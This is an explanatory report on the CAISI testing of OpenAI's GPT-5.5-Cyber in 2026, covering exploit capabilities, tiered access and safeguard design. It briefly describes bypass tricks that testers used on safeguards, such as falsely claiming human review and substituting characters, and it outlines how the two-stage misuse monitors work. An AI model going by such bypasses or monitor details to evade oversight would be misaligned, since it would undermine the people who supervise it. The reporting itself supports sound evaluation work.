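# US government testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 2026

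## Background: AI models that can hack, and the US agency that tests them

In early May 2026, OpenAI said that the US government had tested its general-purpose model GPT-5.5 before release. It said it was also working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to test GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security professionals that refuses fewer requests. CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same week. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

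### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

All large programs contain mistakes. Most do little harm, but some, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, read private data or take the machine over. One of the oldest kinds is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a user's input, but the programmer forgets to check that the input fits. Input that is too long then overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold data the program relies on.

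Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on one model, distinguishes between two skills, discovery and exploit development. Discovery means finding the weak line of code. Exploit development means working out the exact input that corrupts the memory to crash the program or run code the attacker chooses. That input, or the code that delivers it, is called an exploit. A patch is a corrected piece of software that removes the flaw, but it protects a computer only after someone installs it. A flaw that the developers do not yet know about has no patch and is called a zero-day.

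A bank's security team and a criminal reading the bank's code look for the same flaws. Defenders also have uses for exploits, because a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves maintainers from chasing false alarms. A model asked to find a flaw in software often has little evidence of whether the request comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concludes that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

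Defenders have more work to do than attackers, who need only one open flaw. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch and install it on every machine. Much of the argument in the spring of 2026 was about who should get the strongest models first, and how long they should have them before others did.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory.

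Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind, date from 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set the terms for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. When OpenAI spoke in May 2026 of government testing before release, it was describing a practice it had agreed to about twenty months earlier, under another president.

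The Trump administration kept the testing but changed the reasons for it. On 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also told it to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, assess the state of international competition, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

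Hacking was on that list ten months before it caused public alarm. The list did not include any power to make a company hand over a model or to delay a release. Axios had reported that the unit was expected to shift from AI safety to AI acceleration, but the unit kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

CAISI changed directors in April 2026, and accounts of how it happened differ. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hansen, in *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce official, speaking to Mitchell, thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said the decision came while Burns was still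 onboarding. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Lutnick in August that Burns had lost the post four days into the job, as Axios had reported in May.

Burns's last employer mattered because Anthropic was then fighting the government in court. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring it a "supply chain risk". The new director, Chris Fall, had a background in managing government science, unlike Burns, who had come from building the kind of model that CAISI tests. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and had since spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation.

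### Claude Mythos Preview and the alarm in Washington

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The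 maintainers of all three had patched these flaws before Anthropic described them.

Anthropic gave access to the model only to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar abilities spread to people who would misuse them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

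Anthropic had an interest in the model looking formidable, so outside evidence counts for more. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran it on a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

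That range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access, but declined to say whether it could do the same to well-defended ones.

The evidence for a sudden jump in ability is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI pooled about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of three to thirteen months. It was less sure about discovery. High and critical vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased funding for finding them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.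 In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and two security firms about AI security a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, according to a CNBC report cited in Varghese (2026), *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance had championed deregulation of AI but became increasingly worried after a White House briefing on Mythos.

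On 7 April, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Some of the sources for Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

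The government's say over the model's release is less clear. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic gave a different reason, saying it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try on a less risky model. It confirmed that it was discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an unnamed source as saying that the company had briefed senior officials before the release.

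Agencies soon wanted to use the model. On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. Another was more critical: "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government." Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was testing Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation.

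### OpenAI's answer

In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified security professionals models with fewer restrictions on security work. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For those in the highest tiers, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse legitimate security work less often. The model could also help reverse-engineer compiled software, which means examining a finished program for flaws or malicious code without its source code.

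Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads as a reply to Anthropic's hand-picked list. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among the first participants, and all five were also Glasswing partners. In October 2026 Anthropic also moved towards tiered access, launching an expanded verification programme with three levels, and said that Glasswing members would move into one of them.

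In the same announcement, on 16 April, OpenAI said it had given CAISI and UK AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate the model's hacking abilities and its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping attackers. CAISI therefore had access to one of OpenAI's permissive models about three weeks before the statements of early May, which were about that model's successor.

On 21 April OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 people who work on cyber defence across the federal government, most of whom ran day-to-day tasks. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. That week the company also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, aiming to vet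 them and sign them up.

OpenAI planned to release one version of a model to the public with strong safeguards and a more permissive version to defenders through Trusted Access. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, argued at the Washington event that this would bring advanced tools to organisations such as local water utilities, which were not on a list of 50. The plan depends on the public version's safeguards withstanding determined users, and on vetting that keeps the wrong people from getting the permissive version. OpenAI wrote on 14 April that it expected versions of its current safeguards to be sufficient for upcoming, more powerful models.

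OpenAI released GPT-5.5 nine days later. In the last days of April, it began making GPT-5.5-Cyber available to the federal government and what it called "critical cyber defenders", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*. It also published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. On 5 May, NIST announced CAISI's three new agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Two days later, OpenAI announced the limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

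### Timeline, 7 April to 7 May 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. Bessent and Powell warn bank chiefs at the Treasury. |
| 14 April | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber and expands Trusted Access for Cyber. |
| 16 April | OpenAI says that CAISI and UK AISI have access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. |
| 17 April | Wiles and Bessent meet Amodei at the White House. |
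| 21 April | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal cyber staff. Briefings of Five Eyes allies begin the same week. |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5. The press reports that Chris Fall will lead CAISI in place of Collin Burns. |
| Last days of April | OpenAI publishes its cybersecurity action plan and begins to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber to the federal government. |
| 4 May | The press reports that the White House is considering more oversight of new AI models. |
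| 5 May | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. |
| 7 May | OpenAI opens the limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. |

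## What OpenAI and the government said about the testing

### Chris Lehane's post of 5 May

The public claim that the government was testing GPT-5.5-Cyber comes from a LinkedIn post by OpenAI's Chris Lehane on Tuesday 5 May 2026. Reuters covered the post twice that day. Rozen's *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* summarizes it in one sentence, saying that OpenAI had given the government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing, and does not mention GPT-5.5-Cyber. A longer Reuters report by Rozen and Godoy adds that OpenAI "is working with the group to test GPT-5.5-Cyber", referring to CAISI. That wording is the reporters' paraphrase, and they do not quote Lehane on this point.

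Lehane used the past tense for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI gave the government, and the present tense for GPT-5.5-Cyber, on which it is working with CAISI. The present tense could describe a test already under way or one that the two sides were still arranging, and it leaves open whether CAISI would finish before anyone outside OpenAI used the model. By 5 May, OpenAI had been offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to the federal government for several days, and it opened the limited preview on 7 May. Lehane did not say that the government had tested GPT-5.5-Cyber before its release.

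Lehane's statements about GPT-5.5 were already on record. The model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, described CAISI's testing before the launch. CAISI received two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, one close to what the public would get and one that refused fewer requests. CAISI's specialists tested the model's hacking skills on the launch version and switched to the other when it refused. CAISI also worked with other parts of the government to test whether the models could give biology experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security.

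The second checkpoint and GPT-5.5-Cyber are both versions of GPT-5.5 that refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI supplied the checkpoint to testers and offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders, and it does not indicate in its account of the testing that they were the same model. If they were closely related, CAISI knew a good deal about GPT-5.5-Cyber's abilities before Lehane posted, but it would not have known which requests the finished product refused or how well OpenAI's checks on its users worked.

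OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5-Cyber, published on 7 May, does not mention CAISI. It says that conversations with security leaders in federal and state government informed OpenAI's approach, which is a much weaker claim than saying the government tested the model. The post also says that in "alpha testing", an early trial, the model helped run automated mock attacks on critical systems and confirm serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI promised to document that work in a later technical article. It did not name the alpha testers, so the passage is not evidence of what CAISI did.

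### OpenAI's agreement with CAISI

CAISI made its own announcement on the same day as Lehane's post, and some readers probably took the two as one piece of news. OpenAI was not among the three signatories that day, because it already had an agreement from 2024.

Insurance Journal reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) that when OpenAI signed its agreement, CAISI's predecessor worked mainly on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards. Its head was Elizabeth Kelly, a technology adviser to Biden who has since joined Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had since renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios reported that a spokesperson confirmed this included OpenAI and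 Anthropic, whose partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson gave a date for the renegotiation or described the changes to OpenAI's terms.

Most of the terms in the announcement, however, describe CAISI's agreements with frontier developers in general, so they are a reasonable guide to what OpenAI had agreed to but not a substitute for the memorandum itself.

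### The terms of the agreements

The agreements "enable" government evaluation of models before public release, assessment afterward, and other research. The announcement does not commit the companies to submitting every model, set a minimum testing period, or give CAISI the power to delay a release. Some coverage implied a stronger commitment, including a later Reuters report that the three companies would hand over new models before deploying them.

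Among the new signatories, Google DeepMind promised access to its "proprietary models" and data, while Microsoft said it would build shared datasets and workflows with the government's scientists but did not specify any models. xAI, another new signatory, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

The terms also cover testing after release, so they allowed CAISI to examine GPT-5.5-Cyber at any time in May. OpenAI was releasing the model in stages, to government users and selected defenders, with no general release planned. "Before release" could therefore mean before the first outside user got access or before some wider group did. It is unclear from Reuters' report of Lehane's post which he meant, if either.

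CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not name the models. The total appears to include assessments made after release and other research, so it does not show how many models CAISI saw in advance. CAISI could hardly have carried out most of those evaluations in the four weeks since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the testing was already routine by May.

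Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, as OpenAI did with its reduced-refusal checkpoint of GPT-5.5. If a model refuses to write an exploit, testers learn little about whether it could have written one. Someone who later found a way around the refusal could use whatever ability the model has.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less, and has not said whether it gave CAISI the same version defenders received or one with the remaining safeguards also removed. Testing the defenders' version would show what an approved user could get from the product, while testing without those safeguards would come closer to showing the limit of the model's abilities.

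People from other parts of government may take part in the evaluations. They also give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes from specialists at several agencies. This lets CAISI draw on experts who know more than its own staff about a particular kind of weapon or critical system, for example. The announcement does not identify the agencies that took part in each evaluation.

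The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information they could not use in an unclassified test, but outsiders may never see the tasks or the scores. CAISI did not say how many of its evaluations were classified, and it is not publicly known whether the testing of GPT-5.5-Cyber was.

CAISI wrote that the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". They are also meant to help the government clearly understand AI capabilities and international competition. Because the improvements are voluntary, a company decides for itself what to fix when CAISI finds problems. Completing a test under these terms does not amount to government clearance, and Lehane did not describe it that way in the passages Reuters reported.

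### What CAISI's testing had involved before

OpenAI's earlier work with CAISI gives a better idea of what "testing" can mean. In September 2025 OpenAI described more than a year of voluntary collaboration in which CAISI had evaluated its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and other areas relevant to national security. CAISI had also looked for security problems in finished products. The collaboration uncovered a way around OpenAI's protections in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Rozen and Godoy, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computers the agent could reach during a session and posed as the user on other websites where that user was logged in.

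Anthropic had given CAISI public and unreleased models and detailed documentation of known weaknesses and safety mechanisms. The testers got past the safeguards with fairly simple tricks, such as claiming a human had already reviewed a request or substituting characters in the text. Anthropic said it had patched the vulnerabilities.

These exercises measure different things, since a model can be very good at hacking and have safeguards that hold, or be mediocre at it and run inside a product that an outsider can hijack. CAISI's April evaluation of GPT-5.4-Cyber was to cover both hacking ability and safeguards. The reports of Lehane's post contain no such detail about GPT-5.5-Cyber. CAISI plausibly repeated the April exercise on the newer model, but this is an inference from the earlier one.

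### Testing the model and using it

Separately from CAISI's work, federal agencies were also getting cyber models for their own defence. OpenAI offered the government GPT-5.5-Cyber for this purpose in late April, and Nextgov/FCW reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the model to focus on securing critical infrastructure. An agency that accepts such an offer is a customer, and its staff use the model to look for weaknesses they can repair in the systems they are responsible for. CAISI's evaluators instead study the model itself, including what it could do for an attacker, to judge its risks.

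CAISI's testing of a model and agencies' use of it can each go ahead without the other, so an agency's security team might have had GPT-5.5-Cyber for weeks before CAISI finished testing it. OpenAI's offer of the model to the government in April is therefore not evidence that CAISI had approved it, or even examined it, by then.

The two were probably mixed up because OpenAI was discussing both with Washington in the same few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were working to get their cyber models to federal agencies. On 23 April they also gave separate classified briefings to staff of a House committee. A committee aide said the subjects included the security of critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial" scale. These briefings were for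 congressional staff and were not part of the classified testing that CAISI's agreements allow.

At OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-5.4-Cyber two days earlier, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, said she hoped to work with government departments on the most important uses and set up channels for sharing threat intelligence, according to Axios. OpenAI was also trying to provide the model to state governments.

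Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. Under such a rule, an agency's use of GPT-5.5-Cyber would imply that the government had tested it. The framework was still a draft in early May, and CAISI's announcement contained nothing similar.

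### The announcement disappears

On the afternoon of Monday 11 May, the link to the announcement on the Commerce Department's website led to an error message, "Sorry, we cannot find that page," according to Rozen's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link later redirected to CAISI's site. Spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters, which said the reason for the deletion was unclear.

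Reuters found that the page was gone but did not report that anyone had cancelled the agreements or stopped the testing. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* cautioned against assuming a cancellation, noting that CAISI was still operating and that the redirect suggested its relationship with the companies continued.

The Next Web also expected both critics and supporters of US AI policy to take the page's removal as evidence of disagreement inside the government. It wrote that several federal officials had publicly questioned early access because foreign spies might target the models once the government had them. It did not name the officials or connect their doubts to the removal. This is the outlet's interpretation, and neither it nor Reuters had a source who explained why the page was taken down.

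Another possible explanation for the missing page is a dispute over who should announce policy. On 5 May a White House official told Axios that any policy announcement "will come directly from the president", and called talk of possible executive orders speculation. This could mean the White House was unhappy that the Commerce Department had made its announcement first. But the official was speaking about presidential policy in general, six days before Reuters noticed that the page was missing. Routine website maintenance would also fit the known facts.

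After the announcement's web page was removed, its opening paragraphs remained online in an email bulletin that NIST had sent to subscribers, and copies of the full text also exist. OpenAI's system card still described CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5, and neither Reuters nor The Next Web reported any change to OpenAI's agreement.

### What nobody disclosed about GPT-5.5-Cyber

The record on GPT-5.5 is short but has some substance. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, it contains little beyond Lehane's statement that work with CAISI was ongoing.

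| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether CAISI tested it** | Yes, before the launch | OpenAI said on 5 May that it was working with CAISI to test it |
| **Test dates** | Before 23 April; no exact dates | Undisclosed |
| **Version** | A representative launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | Undisclosed |
| **Testers** | CAISI, with unnamed government partners on biology | CAISI; no individuals or partner agencies named |
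| **Tasks** | Capture-the-flag challenges, a vulnerability discovery benchmark and probing by specialists; biology scenarios | Undisclosed |
| **Results** | Brief summaries in OpenAI's system card | None published |

It matters which version CAISI tested because OpenAI changed GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. In May OpenAI described the first preview as primarily more permissive than GPT-5.5, without a significant increase in ability. On 22 June it released an update that it called "more permissive and more capable" for authorised security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). If CAISI tested the May version, its findings might understate what the June version could do. OpenAI has not said whether CAISI tested the update.

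Searches found no CAISI results on GPT-5.5-Cyber published by NIST or OpenAI, not even a company summary. CAISI does publish some of its work, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. It also judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5, the accounts of CAISI's findings come from OpenAI, which could choose what to include and had a commercial interest in the models.

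## How GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5, and how its safeguards were tested

### Three levels of access

OpenAI published far more about what GPT-5.5-Cyber would do for users than about CAISI's work with it. In its 7 May launch post, OpenAI described three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with looser filters for members of Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group.

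| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets it** | Any user | Verified defenders | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, after stronger checks |
| **Intended work** | General, programming and office work | Code review, sorting reports of flaws, malware analysis, reverse engineering, checking patches | Authorised red teaming and penetration testing, and confirming in a controlled setting that a flaw is exploitable |
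| **What stays blocked** | Working exploits, large-scale automated hunting for vulnerabilities, and all clearly malicious work | Credential theft, evading detection, keeping a hidden foothold, deploying malware, attacking other people's systems | Clearly malicious work such as credential theft and writing malware |

Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* describes the main purposes of GPT-5.5-Cyber as writing proofs of concept, which are small pieces of code showing that a flaw is real, and running red teaming and penetration testing. Red teaming and penetration testing are mock attacks that an organisation orders on its own systems to find weaknesses.

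OpenAI illustrated the levels with two examples. In one, the user pointed to public reports of a serious flaw in widely used web software and asked for a working exploit with documentation. With ordinary GPT-5.5, either an automated filter stopped the chat and suggested applying for Trusted Access, or the model declined and offered harmless help, such as a tool for finding affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

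In the other example, the user asked the model to run the exploit against a live machine at a named address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered a plan for checking machines that the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to carry out the attack and tested it by breaking into a local practice service.

Nothing in the second request shows that the user owns the machine or has permission to attack it. Attacks on other people's systems were still against the rules, so OpenAI needed another way to tell whether a target was permitted. It said it paired the model with monitoring for misuse and "approved-use scoping", which appears to mean limiting in advance what each customer may do with the model. The post does not explain how OpenAI would check a target against those limits. In June the company said it would work with customers to add to its safeguards identifiers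 for the systems they run, so that part of the checking was probably incomplete when the preview opened.

### A more permissive model, and then a more capable one

OpenAI trained the May preview mainly to be more permissive rather than much more capable, and warned that it might not outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test. It recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most defenders, and suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber only for authorised work that GPT-5.5 still refused.

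If that description is right, GPT-5.5's test results are a fair guide to the May preview's hacking ability, but not to what it will refuse. Ability and permissiveness are harder to separate for a person using the model than for a tester, because an attack takes many steps and one refusal can end it. A more permissive model may therefore get further with the same skill.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports an internal test of this permissiveness. Daybreak is the company's wider programme of security models and tools for defenders. The test measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login check or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newer general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with the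 outside filters removed for approved users.

The post gives no score for GPT-5.5 and does not specify which version of GPT-5.5-Cyber OpenAI tested. Removing the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference on these requests (1.5% versus 2.0%), because the model's own training made it refuse. OpenAI gave these refusals as its reason for training GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-5.5 may well have behaved the same way.

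A completion rate of 57.3% also means that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than two requests in five. OpenAI treated this as a fault, citing security researchers who had met "persistent refusals". In one example it published, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused a request for a tool to bypass the protections on login data stored on a Mac, while its successor complied. OpenAI's list of blocked activities in May included credential theft, so by August the company had either changed what it blocked or decided that such a tool was acceptable for a vetted tester.

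#### The June version

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives three benchmark results for the more capable version of 22 June, which replaced what the company now called a "permissive-only preview".

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known vulnerability | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities in complex software and write proofs of concept | 63.1% | 69.8% |
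| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% |

CyberGym is a published academic benchmark, although Axios called it internal in its report on the release. OpenAI ran the test itself. The benchmark contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, according to *CyberGym* (2025), the paper that introduced it. In the main task, an AI agent receives a written description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must write a test that triggers the flaw. The best systems scored about 20% when the paper came out.

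A high score therefore shows that a model can use a description to locate a flaw in a large program and trigger it, but not that it could have found the flaw without the description, taken control of a machine or written a sound patch. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) criticise existing security tests in *CyberGym-E2E* for not covering the full path from discovery to repair. Their benchmark covers all of it, with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. OpenAI presented the June model as its strongest for finding flaws and helping to patch them, but none of its three benchmarks, as its post describes them, scores a patch.

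The CyberGym gain of 3.8 points is modest, partly because GPT-5.5 had already solved most of the tasks. The gain on ExploitGym is much larger, with the June model succeeding about 50% more often than GPT-5.5. Writing exploits is also the part of the work closest to an attack. Some of the ExploitGym gap could come from permissiveness, since a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on the task, and OpenAI did not say whether refusals had lowered GPT-5.5's results. Whatever the cause, approved users in late June had a noticeably stronger tool for writing exploits than GPT-5.5.

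In its June post, OpenAI referred to "continued collaboration" with CAISI on "pre-deployment testing for GPT‑5.5 and 5.5-Cyber". The reports of Lehane's 5 May post did not say that the testing came before deployment. OpenAI still did not specify which version CAISI had.

OpenAI released two successors to GPT-5.5-Cyber in 2026. The first, GPT-5.6-Cyber, came out on 10 August and was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks, such as finding zero-days. OpenAI rated it High but not Critical on its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of approved customers and, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), rated it Critical.

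### How the safeguards work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the general model, gives the most detailed account of the safeguards. OpenAI designed them around the danger that a model could search for vulnerabilities on a large scale with little supervision and combine its findings into a working attack.

The first safeguard is refusal training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly help with unauthorised or destructive acts, such as deploying malware, stealing credentials or smuggling data out of a network. It also tried to reduce unnecessary refusals and excessive warnings. This behaviour is part of the model itself, so it applies even if the software around the model fails.

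A two-stage monitor checks conversations with the model. First, a small, fast program called a classifier checks whether the text is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower, more thorough AI model compares the answer with a list of security threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Checking everything with the slower model would presumably take much more computing power, and most conversations have nothing to do with hacking. For people outside Trusted Access, the monitor also blocks large-scale automated vulnerability research and the chaining of exploits, even though defenders do both.

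OpenAI also looks at accounts over time, since a series of harmless-looking requests may add up to an attack. When an account crosses a risk threshold, automated systems, and sometimes a person, review it. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for Trusted Access, or suspend or ban the account. The company called this "a coarse tool" because it can affect legitimate defenders.

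Many people use GPT-5.5 through another company's app. According to the web version of the card, OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. It also arranged with customers who do a lot of security work either to keep content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk, so that its staff can investigate, or to share information about threats.

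Trusted Access adds identity checks. Verified users can bypass some of the monitor's blocks, but they must give OpenAI a name and an organisation to hold responsible. From 1 June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on a login method that resists phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a fake website to capture their password. Physical security keys resist phishing because they check the site's address and don't work on a fake one. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system had equivalent protection. From 1 September, OpenAI required physical security keys for every individual account in Daybreak.

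OpenAI loosened the refusals for users of GPT-5.5-Cyber and relied more on identity, monitoring and account controls. Most published tests concern the refusals and the monitor.

### What the safeguard tests found

OpenAI tested how often GPT-5.5's answers followed its security policy on two sets of difficult prompts. One set came from real conversations with identifying details removed, and the other was synthetic, written to cover rare situations. Both included legitimate and forbidden requests. On the synthetic set, GPT-5.5 scored 0.975, about the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking (0.973). On the real conversations, it scored 0.928, lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking (0.964) and the older GPT-5.3-Codex (0.952).

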